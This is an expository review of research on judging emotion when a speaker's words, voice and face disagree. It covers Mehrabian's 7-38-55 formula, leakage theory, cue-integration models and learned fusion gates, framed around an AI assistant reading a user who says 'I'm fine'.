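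Zaki and colleagues also had coders rate the speakers' nonverbal displays from 0 to 6. The average was 2.75 for happy stories and 2.11 for unhappy ones, which suggests that people tone down negative expressions. Speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive toned them down less, and observers with silent video read those speakers' unhappy stories better. A strained look may therefore be more informative than a polite smile, at least in an expressive person, but an assistant can't easily tell whether a user is expressive after only ten minutes together.

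Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, reported from five experiments that people read emotions better from the voice alone than from voice and picture together. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Listening is underrated*, one explanation Kraus offers is that people are good at masking their feelings with their faces. But when Kraus rescored the answers with a correlation-based measure, three of the five experiments showed no significant difference. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a reanalysis of all five, concluded that the advantage was too slight to matter in practice.

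The weaker finding, that observers often lose little without the picture, fits an eye-tracking study of 107 Dutch parents. Wever, van Houtum and colleagues (2022), in *Eyes on you*, measured how long the parents looked at the eyes of people telling emotional stories. Parents who looked at the eyes more were not significantly more accurate.

### Would the words still win in a conflict?

In these recordings, words, voice and face mostly conveyed the same emotion. Zaki and colleagues say their speakers' words and prosody probably gave the same information, and they leave conflicting channels to later research. The channel that is most useful on average could still be the wrong one to follow when another contradicts it.

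A defender of words can answer with some arithmetic. Suppose the words point to the right feeling in 70 moments out of 100 and the face does so in 55 (the numbers are invented). If both are right in 45 moments, then only the words are right in 25 and only the face is right in 10. In general,

accuracy of words − accuracy of face = P(only the words are right) − P(only the face is right),

because the moments when both are right or both are wrong cancel out. So if the words are more accurate overall, they must also win most of the moments when exactly one of the two is right.

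The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the kinds of disagreement that occurred in the recordings. Zaki and colleagues describe a friend who tells you, with a neutral face and voice, that she has failed an important exam. Her words are the better signal because you can work out how she feels from what happened, while her face shows almost nothing. But "I'm fine, let's carry on" reveals little about how the speaker feels, and the face may show more.

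Hall and Schmid Mast describe two tests that are closer to the user's situation, the Interpersonal Perception Task and the Situational Interpretations Test. Both use speech that reveals little about the right answer, and in both, nonverbal cues contribute more to accuracy than words do. Hall and Schmid Mast suspect that people attend to the words first and turn to the face and voice mainly when the words are uninformative or plainly contradict them. So the experiments give little reason to trust a stock phrase, and the case for trusting it rests mostly on the argument from respect.

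### Speakers with something to hide

The speakers in most of these studies also had little reason to conceal anything. Students competing for $2 may hide that they feel beaten, but they have little to lose if it shows. Zaki's speakers chose which stories to tell, and two of the original 14 refused to let the researchers use their recordings, which may have removed some of the most private material.

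Hodges and Kezer's experiment is the defenders' best reply, because its speakers were probably guarded. They were nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States. A white American woman interviewed them about themselves and about more sensitive subjects, such as the role of women in the two societies. Coders rated how closely the thoughts the men later reported matched what they had said aloud, and the average was only 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. One man was thinking about an idea he'd had recently when he told the interviewer that he didn't like to describe himself.

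The observers were 326 white American students, who each watched four of the interviews. Their average accuracy was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hodges and Kezer measured how closely each guess followed the speaker's words, and found that guesses closer to the words were more accurate. When the men were largely saying what they thought, accuracy rose by 0.03 on an adjusted scale for each additional point of closeness. Hodges and Kezer had expected no benefit when speech and thought matched poorly, but accuracy still rose by 0.01 per point.

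This is evidence that words help even with people who leave a lot unsaid, but it doesn't cover users who conceal bad news. When words and thoughts matched poorly in this study, the speaker was thinking about something else, not the opposite of what he said. Someone who says "I'm fine" to hide distress has chosen the words to mislead. Hodges and Kezer also didn't tell observers to follow the words, so those who did may simply have been paying closer attention. The researchers suggest a later experiment with explicit instructions.

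### When the answer key is also a report

The most awkward objection is that all these studies score observers against the speaker's own report, which may favour the speaker's words from the start. Hall and Schmid Mast acknowledge part of the problem. Their speakers heard themselves talk during the replay, which may have influenced what they wrote, even though they were told to report only what they remembered. Zaki's speakers used a slider instead of writing, but they heard their recordings too.

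Defenders have good answers to some of these objections. The speakers' private reports weren't copies of what they had said aloud, or Hodges and Kezer's match would have been much closer to 3. There is also no obvious replacement for these reports. Observers' judgments aren't suitable because, as El-Tawil and colleagues point out, observers consistently agree with each other more than they agree with the speaker. A physical measure would be more independent, but a fast pulse alone can't distinguish dread from excitement. *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony* describes an experiment that recorded the heart rates of 28 speakers as they watched their own videos, but the speakers also rated their feelings.

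Those answers work for people who will tell a researcher in private what they kept from the person in front of them, but not for people who deny distress to everyone, themselves included. Someone like that would say "I'm fine" to the assistant and then set the slider to "positive", and an observer who had noticed the strain would be marked wrong.

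## The case for trusting the face and voice

People who trust the face and voice often begin with the example of someone who denies their distress to everyone, including themselves. They argue that speakers control their words better than their face or voice. A user can easily say "I'm fine", but it is harder to keep a bright voice and a relaxed face while also concentrating on a task, and whatever the user fails to control will still reflect the feeling. They conclude that when the channels conflict, an assistant should believe the one that is harder to control. Ekman and Friesen quote Freud's version of this idea, that when a person's lips are silent, "betrayal oozes out of him at every pore".

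### Which parts of the body should leak

Ekman and Friesen's leakage theory uses three properties to predict which parts of the body will reveal what a person is trying to hide. Sending capacity is how much a body part can show, which depends on how fast it moves, how many distinct patterns it can make and how easily others can see it. External feedback is the reaction a person notices from others. Internal feedback is the person's own awareness of what the body part is doing.

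These properties tend to go together. Faces move quickly and in many ways, so people watch and comment on them, and everyone learns to monitor their own. Hardly anyone comments on feet, so people pay little attention to their own.

| Body part | Sending capacity and feedback | What happens when a person hides a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Highest | The person fakes expressions well, but brief flashes of the real one may escape |
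| Hands | Middle | The person may keep them still but seldom uses them to fake a feeling; tearing at a fingernail can give it away |
| Legs and feet | Lowest | The person neglects them, so restless or tense movements give the most away |

This ranking is awkward for an assistant with a webcam, which usually shows only the face and perhaps the hands. Ekman and Friesen write that the face is equipped "to lie the most and leak the most". An ordinary observer will mostly see the false expression, because the leak is a micro-expression, which is infrequent and easy to miss.

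The ranking doesn't include the voice, and the theory's logic doesn't make clear where it belongs. Speakers hear themselves, and listeners complain about tone, so speakers may get more feedback on their voices than on their hands.

Ekman and Friesen illustrated the theory with silent films of psychiatric patients. They were confident that a patient was hiding something, and could say what it was, in only three of their 120 interviews with 40 women. One of these patients had been admitted with delusions and was now playing down her illness, although she was still anxious and confused. Of the 27 observers who saw only her head, 70% described her as cheerful and 18% as tense. Of the 28 who saw only her body, 11% described her as cheerful and 68% as tense.

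So the observers who saw her face were the ones she misled. The films of another patient gave a less clear result. Both groups thought she looked anxious, probably because she stopped pretending near the end and cried. Ekman and Friesen acknowledge that they could have been wrong about what the patients were concealing. They also didn't compare any of the films with the patients' words, so the experiment can't show that body movements are a more reliable signal than words.

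The theory has two further complications. First, people who know where they leak can learn to stop. Ekman and Friesen expected that publicity might partly abolish the effect they described, and they already excepted actors, diplomats and successful used-car salesmen. Second, people manage their nonverbal behaviour as well as their words. *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (1992) reviews dozens of studies of how people present themselves without words. Users who know that an assistant is reading their faces may well start to manage their expressions more.

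The other complication supports trusting the face and voice. Some people know they have two conflicting feelings and want to convey both, but take responsibility for only one. Ekman and Friesen suggest that such a person puts the less acceptable feeling into an ordinary, visible expression, which they can later deny. The user who says "I'm fine" with a long, weary look may be doing this. If so, the look deserves attention because the user meant the assistant to notice it, however well they control their face.

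### Where 7, 38 and 55 per cent come from

The most famous argument for trusting the face and voice is a formula. Mehrabian, in *Silent Messages*, gives it as

total liking = 7% verbal liking + 38% vocal liking + 55% facial liking.

The numbers come from two experiments published in 1967, in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged how much a speaker liked someone. In one, they heard single words such as "dear" or "terrible" in tones that could contradict the word, and the tone influenced their judgments far more than the word did. In the other, 37 women studying psychology heard the word "maybe" in different tones and saw photographs of different facial expressions. The face influenced their judgments about one and a half times as much as the voice did.

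No one in either experiment judged words, voice and face together. The formula joins the two results through the voice, which appeared in both. Let the voice's weight be v. The published figures imply that the face had a weight of about 1.45v (55/38) and the words about 0.18v (7/38). The weights must add up to 1, so

v + 1.45v + 0.18v = 1,

which makes v about 0.38, the face 0.55 and the words 0.07. Dori-Hacohen (2024), in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*, notes that this combined result appears in the last paragraph of the second paper.

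Combining the two experiments assumes that the voice was an equally strong signal in both. If the tones in one were more extreme than in the other, the ratio of 7 to 55 between words and face would change, and nobody had measured that ratio directly. The weights also depend on the materials, because a channel can only sway a judge if it varies. Lapakko (2007) points out in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal* that using the single word "maybe" made language largely irrelevant by design. Noller cites research in which how much people relied on what they saw over what they heard depended on the emotion, the judge's sex and how far the channels disagreed. If so, the weights of 55 for the face and 38 for the voice can't be constants either.

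The formula can give the wrong answer when treated as a general rule. Suppose a user says "I feel dreadful" with a brave smile and a warm voice, and each channel is scored from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). If the words score −1 and the voice and face score 0.5 each, the total is −0.07 + 0.19 + 0.275, or about 0.4, so the assistant would conclude that the user felt rather good.

Mehrabian warns against this use of his equation, which comes from experiments on liking and disliking and does not apply unless people are talking about their feelings or attitudes. In a letter that Lapakko quotes, he asked how anyone could think words were only 7% of a message about which desk drawer holds an eraser. Yet of the 79 websites Lapakko examined that repeated the 93% figure, 75 did not question it.

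"I'm fine, let's carry on" is at least partly about a feeling, so it is closer to Mehrabian's case than the eraser is, but it doesn't show whether the user likes anybody. Dori-Hacohen objects that Mehrabian put an unusual situation, in which the channels disagree, at the centre. That is a good objection to a general theory of communication, but it is weaker here because the assistant has to handle exactly that situation. The trouble with using the formula is that it describes what judges concluded about a photograph and a recorded word, and there was no feeling behind the combination for them to get right or wrong.

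### Happy words in an angry voice

Later experiments used whole sentences and more emotions. The Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech (T-RES) presents sentences with angry, fearful, sad, happy or neutral words, spoken in any of the same five tones. A listener might hear "My best friend is leaving the country" in a happy voice, or "I got first place" in an angry one. The listener then rates from 1 to 6 how much they agree that the speaker is happy, for example.

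Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues, in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language*, gave a Hebrew version to 40 younger adults, with an average age of 25, and 40 older ones, with an average age of 70. A professional radio actress recorded all the sentences. When the listeners rated each sentence as a whole, the average ratings for an emotion that appeared in only one channel were:

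| Where the emotion appeared | Younger listeners | Older listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the tone | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| Only in the words | 2.87 | 3.61 |

The younger listeners relied mainly on the tone, as 80 young English speakers had done in an earlier study, while the older listeners relied slightly more on the words. Both groups gave clearly higher ratings to an emotion that appeared only in the words than to one that appeared in neither the words nor the tone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that words hardly matter.

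Listeners also couldn't ignore a channel when asked to. When asked to rate only the anger in the tone, they gave sentences without an angry tone an average of 2.0 if the words weren't angry either, and 2.6 if they were. *More than words* (Taitelbaum-Swead et al., 2022) reports the same difficulty across several T-RES studies with more than 180 young listeners. Jing and Laban cite the T-RES as one reason for scoring conflict on a continuous scale.

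These results are good evidence that younger listeners rely on tone, but not that tone is right. The instructions didn't define any answers as "right" or "wrong", and the actress was presumably neither angry nor happy. Ben-David and colleagues imagine a grandfather whose granddaughter says "I feel wonderful today" in an angry voice, and worry that an older listener could misinterpret what she truly intends. They assume the anger is her true message, but she could be delighted about her day and annoyed with her brother for trying to grab the phone.

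A defender could reply that young adults probably rely on tone because it has served them well. The age difference weakens this argument, since a 70-year-old has had far more practice. Ben-David and colleagues offer several explanations for the older group's ratings, including changes in hearing and a weaker ability to ignore a distracting channel. But they also mention research in which older adults gave more weight to posture than to faces, which those researchers attributed to lifelong social experience. The T-RES can't show which age group reads people better.

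The reply works best for feelings that speakers mean to express, as the sarcastic user does. Speakers and listeners share conventions about tone, so when listeners rely on tone, their judgment is fairly good evidence of what such a speaker meant. Their judgment is much weaker evidence about someone hiding a feeling, and an actress's deliberate anger shows little about how suppressed worry sounds.

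The age difference also matters for AI systems that learn from listeners' labels. If a developer asked 25-year-olds to label recordings in which tone and words conflict, many of the "correct" answers would follow the tone, whereas labels from 70-year-olds would follow the words more often.

### The cost of missing distress

Defenders can accept most of these objections and still argue that an assistant should act on a strained face. Ignoring real distress may do serious harm, whereas asking an unnecessary question costs a user a few seconds and some irritation. Let p be the probability that the user is hiding distress, M the cost of missing it and Q the cost of a needless question. If asking would prevent the harm, the assistant should ask when

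p × M > (1 − p) × Q, which is the same as p > Q / (Q + M).

Suppose missing distress is 20 times as bad as a needless question. The threshold is then 1/21, or just under 5%. Suppose also that 3% of users are hiding distress, and that a strained look is three times as common among them as among everyone else. The odds of distress rise from 3:97 to 9:97 when the assistant sees the look, so p rises to about 8.5%. The assistant should ask, even though more than nine out of ten users with that look aren't hiding distress. (All these numbers are invented.)

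The argument therefore works even if a strained face is often misleading, as long as distressed people look strained more often than others do. If the look were equally common in both groups, it would leave p at 3%, and the assistant would have no more reason to question strained users than relaxed ones. The result also depends on the starting figure. If only one user in a thousand were hiding distress, the same look would raise p to about 0.3%, far below the threshold. A mental-health service might therefore need a different rule for responding to a strained face than a tax form would.

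The argument also doesn't support believing the face. An assistant that concluded "this user is distressed" when the probability was 8.5% would be wrong most of the time, and it might tell a colleague or a doctor something false. A single needless question is a small annoyance, but a user who gets one every ten minutes may switch off the camera.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that asking prevents the harm. The answer comes in words, and a person determined to hide distress can say "I'm fine" again.

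### When patients deny suicidal thoughts

Psychiatrists have studied this problem in patients who died by suicide. For *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (2003), Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs collected the hospital charts of 76 such patients from across the United States. The patients died in hospital or soon after leaving, though a few survived for a time in a vegetative state. Two of the researchers read the notes from each patient's last week and rated symptoms on a standard scale from 1 to 6.

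Of the 50 patients whose charts recorded their last statement about suicidal thoughts, 78% had denied having any. Also, 28% of all 76 patients had agreed with staff not to harm themselves. But 79% had shown severe or extreme anxiety or agitation during the week. One patient's notes describe pacing and hand-wringing on the same day as repeated denials.

Defenders of the face and voice can point to this stark conflict between what people said and how they behaved. Busch and colleagues conclude that a denial alone is not a reliable basis for judging risk, and the evidence supports them. Staff had asked, as a careful assistant would, but the answers often gave no warning. Some of the denials may have been true at the time, because the patients' symptoms rose and fell a great deal within the week, but a denial that stops being true within hours is no safer to rely on than a false one.

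The 79% figure is much harder to interpret, because everyone in the study had died. If just as many comparable patients who survived had been severely agitated at some point in an average week, agitation would be useless as a warning, just as a strained look is useless if it is equally common in both groups of users. The researchers acknowledge that they had no matched comparison group. The notes weren't standardised, and some data were missing, including the last answer about suicidal thoughts for 26 patients. The two raters also knew the patients had died when they looked for signs of anxiety, and they recorded the worst point of the week, which pushes the figure up.

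Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* studied 157 people who had died by suicide, comparing those who had denied suicidal thoughts when last asked with those who had admitted them. Most had anxiety or agitation noted in their charts. Because everyone in the study had died, it can't show how many anxious patients survive.

An earlier study that Busch and colleagues describe gives better support because it included survivors. It followed 954 patients, 25 of whom died by suicide. Severe anxiety was linked to suicide within a year, but stated suicidal thoughts were not, and were more common among the patients who did not die by suicide. Severe anxiety is therefore a warning sign, at least among psychiatric patients.

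This doesn't show that the face is a reliable signal. Busch and colleagues rated whole charts, which recorded sleep, appetite and behaviour as well as what patients told staff. The nurses and doctors who wrote the notes had hours or days to observe each patient, and some of the most alarming things they recorded were patients' own statements. The patient who paced and wrung their hands, for example, had also said that they were afraid of hurting themselves.

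## The case for weighing each channel by its reliability

The reliability of words, faces and voices varies with the person and the situation. Listeners have much more reason to doubt a psychiatric patient who denies suicidal thoughts than a colleague who complains that the office is cold. A webcam shows less of a face in a dark room, and a sore throat can flatten a cheerful voice. People who favour weighing the channels therefore argue that an assistant should estimate how reliable each one is for this person at this moment and give more weight to the more reliable ones, rather than always favouring the same channel.

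*Cue Integration* (Zaki, 2013) compares judging emotions to ordinary perception. Someone who sees one thing and hears another should rely on hearing in the dark and on sight in a noisy room. The paper's social example is a woman who is sobbing and has just won an Olympic gold medal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of gold medallists are happy, and that 10% of the happy ones and 50% of the unhappy ones sob. Out of 1,000 medallists, 95 happy and 25 unhappy ones would sob, so the probability that a sobbing medallist is happy is 95/120, or 79%. The medal outweighs the tears because it is more closely linked to happiness.

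### The inverse-variance rule

Perception research has an exact version of this idea. The variance of an estimate measures how widely its errors scatter. Suppose a system has two estimates of the same quantity, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and gives them the weights w and 1 − w. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has the variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

This is smallest when w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), so each estimate should have a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance. With any number of estimates x₁, x₂ and so on, the rule becomes

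combined estimate = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), with variance 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

The combined variance is always lower than that of the best single estimate, which is the argument for keeping even a poor channel.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule when they look at a virtual raised ridge and feel it at the same time. Observers saw a three-dimensional image in a mirror while two devices pushed back against their thumb and index finger. The researchers first measured how well people could compare heights with one sense alone. By touch, people needed a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height to detect it. By sight, they needed 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one. Given those thresholds, the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clean image and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

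The researchers then made the seen and felt heights of a 55-millimetre ridge differ by up to 6 millimetres, and asked people which of two ridges seemed taller. People's judgments were close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have adjusted how much weight they gave each sense within the second that each ridge appeared.

### The user's answer in numbers

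For the user who says "I'm fine, let's carry on", suppose the system reads each channel's valence on the scale from −1 to 1. The words come out at +0.6, the flat voice at −0.4 and the strained face at −0.5. Suppose also that the words are normally a good guide, the voice a weaker one and the briefly glimpsed face the weakest, with variances of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36. The combined estimate is

(0.6/0.04 − 0.4/0.16 − 0.5/0.36) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.16 + 1/0.36) = 11.1/34.0 ≈ +0.33.

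Now suppose the user has a reason to hide a feeling, such as their manager being in the room. The system raises the variance it assigns to the words to 1. The typical error is then one point on a scale two points wide, so the words get very little weight.

| Channel | Reading | Variance, no reason to hide | Weight | Variance, reason to hide | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +0.6 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.10 |
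| Voice | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Face | −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Combined estimate | | | +0.33 | | −0.33 |

The user's sentence, voice and face are the same in both cases, but raising the variance assigned to the words has moved the estimate from mildly positive to mildly negative. The estimate crosses zero when that variance reaches about 0.15. Under this rule, a disagreement about which channel to trust becomes a disagreement about the variances. Always trusting the words amounts to assigning them a tiny variance, and always trusting the face and voice amounts to assigning the words a huge one.

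At the crossing point, the system would report a neutral user, although no channel gave a neutral reading. The estimate of +0.33 has the same problem, because it describes a mild contentment that isn't in the words, the voice or the face. The formula also overstates the system's certainty. The combined variance depends only on the channels' variances, not their readings, so in the first case it is 0.03 whether the three channels agree perfectly or contradict each other.

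### What the rule assumes

Weighing each channel by its reliability is optimal only if the channels' errors are independent. A bad back could tighten the user's face and flatten their voice at once, and the system would then count one backache as two pieces of evidence for unhappiness. Adding posture and gaze would make this worse, because a bad back affects those too.

The rule also assumes that errors scatter evenly around the truth. Variance doesn't measure a consistent error in one direction. If a user's face looks angry at rest, a classifier may give the same wrong reading every time, and a system that measured only the scatter would trust it completely. Concealment also produces a consistent error, since a person hiding bad news will usually sound more cheerful than they feel. Raising the variance of the words represents this only crudely. Subtracting the usual exaggeration would be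 better, but the system would need to know how much this user exaggerates.

If the system's only reason to suspect that a user is hiding something is the strained face, it counts the strain twice, once to lower the weight of the words and again as a sign of negative emotion. A separate reason for suspicion, such as the manager in the room, avoids this problem.

Finally, all the channels must estimate the same thing, and the worked example casts doubt on that. If the words and the voice both measured one feeling, with variances of 0.04 and 0.16, they would typically differ by about √0.20, or 0.45. They actually differ by 1.0, and a gap that large would occur only about 2.5% of the time. Either the assumed variances are too small or the words and the voice reflect different things. Ernst and Banks kept the conflicts between senses to 11% or less, and suggested that with larger ones people might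 discount one sense altogether.

### Do the signals share a cause?

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience sees the puppet's mouth move in time with it. If the puppet were on the other side of the theatre, the illusion would fail. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned this observation into a model with two steps. The observer first estimates the probability p that a sight and a sound have a common cause, using the distance between them and a prior expectation of how often such signals belong together. The observer's final estimate is then a mixture:

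estimate = p × (estimate from both signals combined) + (1 − p) × (estimate from one signal alone).

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw a brief flash and heard a tone at the same moment, each in one of five positions from left to right. After each trial, people pressed one button to report where the flash had been and another for the tone. They located flashes much more precisely than tones, with typical errors of about 2 degrees and 9 degrees. The inverse-variance rule would therefore give sight about 95% of the weight, and people who always combined the signals would have placed each tone almost exactly where they placed the flash. The flash influenced where people placed the tone much less than that, and its influence weakened as the distance between the two grew.

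The researchers compared the models by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the answers that people actually gave. A model that never combined the signals scored 25 points lower than the common-cause model on average, while a model that always combined them scored 311 points lower. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of such experiments, describes the change from combining signals to separating them as gradual, with partial combination at intermediate distances. *Repeated exposure to either consistently spatiotemporally congruent or consistently incongruent audiovisual stimuli* found that the prior expectation also shifts after people spend time with signals that always match or never do.

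The same calculation works for the user's words and voice, leaving out the face for simplicity. Suppose the prior probability that they reflect the same feeling is 0.5, and that when they reflect different things, those things typically differ by about 0.7. If the readings were only 0.2 apart, the probability of a common cause would be 0.64. With the actual gap of 1.0, it is 0.24. The words and voice combined give +0.40 and the words alone give +0.60, so weighting each estimate by its probability gives 0.24 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.60, or about +0.55. The flat voice has much less influence than under the simple rule.

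But this result depends on choosing the words as the fallback signal. Körding's subjects didn't face that choice, because they reported both positions. The model can show that averaging is a mistake, but not which channel carries the feeling. If the user is tired but happy with the form, the voice reflects the tiredness and the words reflect their opinion of the form, so +0.55 is a sensible answer to how the form is going. If the user is hiding distress, the words reflect politeness and the voice reflects the distress, so the system should fall back on the voice.

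### How people judge conflicting faces and voices

If people weigh emotional channels by reliability, each channel should matter more when the other is ambiguous. Massaro and Egan (1996), in *Perceiving Affect from the Voice and the Face*, tested this with a computer-generated face and an amateur actor's recordings of a neutral word, each at three levels of emotion. Subjects judged each face alone, each voice alone and all nine combinations as either "happy" or "angry". They used both channels, and each had more influence when the other was ambiguous.

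Massaro and Egan found that a model which multiplies the evidence fitted these choices better than one which adds it. If the face alone supports "happy" with strength f and the voice alone with strength v, the multiplying model gives

P(happy) = f × v / (f × v + (1 − f) × (1 − v)).

If a face is clearly happy (f = 0.9) and the voice is ambiguous (v = 0.5), the formula gives 0.9, so the voice has no effect. A simple average would give 0.7. The multiplication already accounts for reliability, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

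A drawback of multiplying probabilities is that, when there are more than two possible answers, one can win by a wide margin mainly because no classifier ruled it out. In the late-fusion example, averaging the classifiers gave 40% for neutral, while multiplying the same probabilities and rescaling them gives 69%.

People don't seem able to stop combining face and voice. De Gelder and Vroomen found that when they told people to judge by only one, the other still influenced the judgments. The balance between the two varies widely between experiments. In Santorelli's *Perception of Emotion from Facial Expression and Affective Prosody*, 37 people saw 240 clips in which the face and voice conflicted, and they mostly followed the face, with some blending. In *Joint-Processing of Audio-Visual Signals in Human Perception of Conflicting Synthetic Character Emotions*, by Mower, Lee and colleagues,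 13 people rated an animated character with a professional actress's recorded voice, and they mostly followed the voice. A defender of weighting would expect this, because the animated face wasn't very expressive and so the voice was better evidence.

In Mower and colleagues' experiment, the balance between face and voice also changed from one pairing to another. People rated each face and voice alone and then together, and the combined rating usually fell between the other two. When an angry voice accompanied a happy face, the valence rating was about a third of the way from the voice's rating to the face's. When a happy voice accompanied a sad face, it was about four-fifths of the way. With fixed weights, the two fractions would have been the same. Judgments of how calm or excited the character was depended almost entirely on the voice. They differed reliably from the face-only ratings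 in 10 of the 12 conflicting pairs, and from the voice-only ratings in just one. The experiment had only 13 raters, so the individual fractions are rough.

One of their findings fits the common-cause model less well. The combined rating moved further from the voice's rating as the face and voice grew further apart, whereas the flashes had less influence on the tones as the distance grew. The task may explain this, because raters had to give one answer for one character and could not say that the face and voice were unrelated.

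### When a cue changes its meaning

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, put the weighting idea to a numerical test. They showed 465 people a cartoon character who spun a wheel for one of three cash prizes. Some trials showed only the prize, some only the character's face afterwards, and some both, paired at random so that a character might scowl at the top prize. People rated eight emotions from 1 to 9. Ong and colleagues then used the ratings from the single-cue trials to predict the ratings for both cues together:

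P(e | prize, face) ∝ P(e | prize) × P(e | face) / P(e),

where P(e) is how common the emotion e is in general. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings. Predictions from the face alone reached 0.73, and from the prize alone 0.69.

In the conflicting trials, people followed whichever cue was positive, whether it was the face or the prize. Ong and colleagues traced this to reliability, which they measured by the uncertainty left in people's ratings after a single cue. A positive face left 1.60 bits of uncertainty and a negative one 2.66, so people were much surer what a smile meant than what a frown meant. The formula gave smiles more weight without being programmed to. If this holds outside gambling games, which the researchers don't assume, people would also give the user's strained look less weight than a smile.

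A second experiment replaced the faces with short remarks such as "awesome" and "meh", and the approach could not account for all the ratings. People who read only the remark "dang" rated the character's happiness at 2.66 out of 9. The rating for winning one large prize, with no remark, was 8.18. When the character said "dang" after winning that prize, the rating was 8.75. A weighted average of 2.66 and 8.18 can't be higher than 8.18, whatever the weights. The win had changed the meaning of "dang" from disappointment to something like amazement.

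The sarcastic user's complaint about the crashed form is the same case in reverse. If the system scores the words on their own at +0.6, the combined estimate can't fall below −0.5, the lowest of the three readings, even if the user is furious. Zaki mentions a related effect: people who see a happy face and hear a sad voice may conclude that the person is embarrassed, a feeling that neither channel shows by itself. To reach conclusions like these, a system has to interpret each channel in light of the others, which an omni-modal model can do in principle but separate classifiers can't.

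Like the T-RES, these experiments show how people judge emotions but not whether their judgments are right. Ernst and Banks could check their observers against a ridge of known height, but the cartoon gambler and the animated character had no feelings to check against. Zaki treats this as an advantage for research, since researchers can model how people judge emotions without knowing what anyone felt. It is a serious gap for an assistant, because a channel's variance is its typical distance from the truth, and the system needs some measure of the truth to calculate it.

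### Learned gates

In practice, developers seldom measure variances. Instead, they train a gate, a small network that takes in the channels and outputs a weight for each. It usually gives each channel a score aₘ and, as in attention, makes the channel's weight proportional to exp(aₘ).

A gate reproduces the inverse-variance rule exactly if its score aₘ for each channel is −ln σₘ², because exp(aₘ) then equals 1/σₘ². For the user's words, voice and face, scores of 3.22, 1.83 and 1.02 would produce the weights of 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08 in the table above. Because the scores depend on the recording, a gate can lower the weight of the face when the room is dark and raise it again when the light improves.

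A developer could skip the training and ask a model how good its evidence is. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini. The model judged the words, the voice, the picture and all three together, and each time gave its confidence in several emotions and a score for the quality of the data. Weighting by the quality scores didn't help. Across three collections of emotional clips, its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of eight. Larger models may assess their evidence better, but the experiment shows how weighting by reliability fails when the reliabilities are wrong. If the system in the worked example mistakenly gave the badly lit face a variance of 0.01, the face would receive about three-quarters of the weight and the estimate would drop from +0.33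 to −0.29.

A trained gate gets its idea of reliability from labels. During training, it receives a recording together with the emotion that counts as correct, and the training procedure adjusts its scores until the weighted result matches the label more closely. Suppose the people who wrote the labels had, without thinking about it, formed their judgments as

label = 0.7 × words + 0.2 × voice + 0.1 × face.

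A gate with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would then make no errors in training, whatever the speakers had felt. A gate with the best weights for predicting the speakers' feelings would do worse, and further training would push it towards the labellers' weights.

In *EmoMM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use clips with separate labels for the words, the voice and the picture, and one overall label. As part of a method for redirecting a model's attention, they train a gate to give more weight to the channels whose own label matches the overall one. If only the voice disagrees with the overall label, the gate's target is about half the weight each for the words and picture and almost none for the voice. In their collection, the labels for the words matched the overall labels most closely, so a gate trained on it will tend to favour words. The match could be closest because words are the best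 guide to feelings or because the labellers relied on them, and we can't tell which from the labels.

The choice of labels could change the weights greatly. The excitement scores from El-Tawil and colleagues' voice model agreed moderately with listeners' ratings but hardly at all with the speakers' own. A gate trained on the listeners' ratings would probably give the voice considerable weight in judging excitement, while the same gate trained on the speakers' ratings would probably give that voice model almost none.

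## The case for keeping the conflict open and asking the person

A gate turns several readings into one, however good its labels are, and people who want to keep the conflict open object to that step. They see the mismatch as some of the more useful information the assistant has, because it is a sign that any single reading leaves something out. An assistant that picks one reading or averages them loses that information. These critics would rather the assistant note the disagreement and, where the answer matters, ask the user to explain.

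### Mismatches that carry a meaning

Speakers often produce a mismatch on purpose. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026), in *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, sort mismatches by what they do in a conversation:

| What the mismatch does | Intended? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the message | Yes | Sarcastic praise; harsh words said fondly |
| Softens the message | Yes | Sincere criticism with a friendly face; a compliment played down |
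| Leaks a feeling | No | Distress behind calm words; amusement behind serious ones |

Suppose a friend brings you a cake and you say "You're terrible, you really shouldn't have" in a delighted voice. A system that averages the harsh words and the warm voice could score the remark as neutral, although your friend would understand the affection at once.

Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella wanted to make animated characters more realistic, but their experiment also bears on reading people. They had a language model choose facial expressions and movements for the last line of each of 18 short scenes. In early trials the model received only a line such as "This was a complete disaster", and it chose a furrowed brow and slumped shoulders to match. When it also received the social situation, it successfully chose expressions and movements that didn't match the words, and people who watched the animations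 noticed the intended shift in the character's attitude. The researchers had designed the scenes to invite a mismatch, so ordinary conversation is probably harder. Still, the result suggests that a system needs information about the situation, such as whether the form has just crashed, to work out what a mismatch means.

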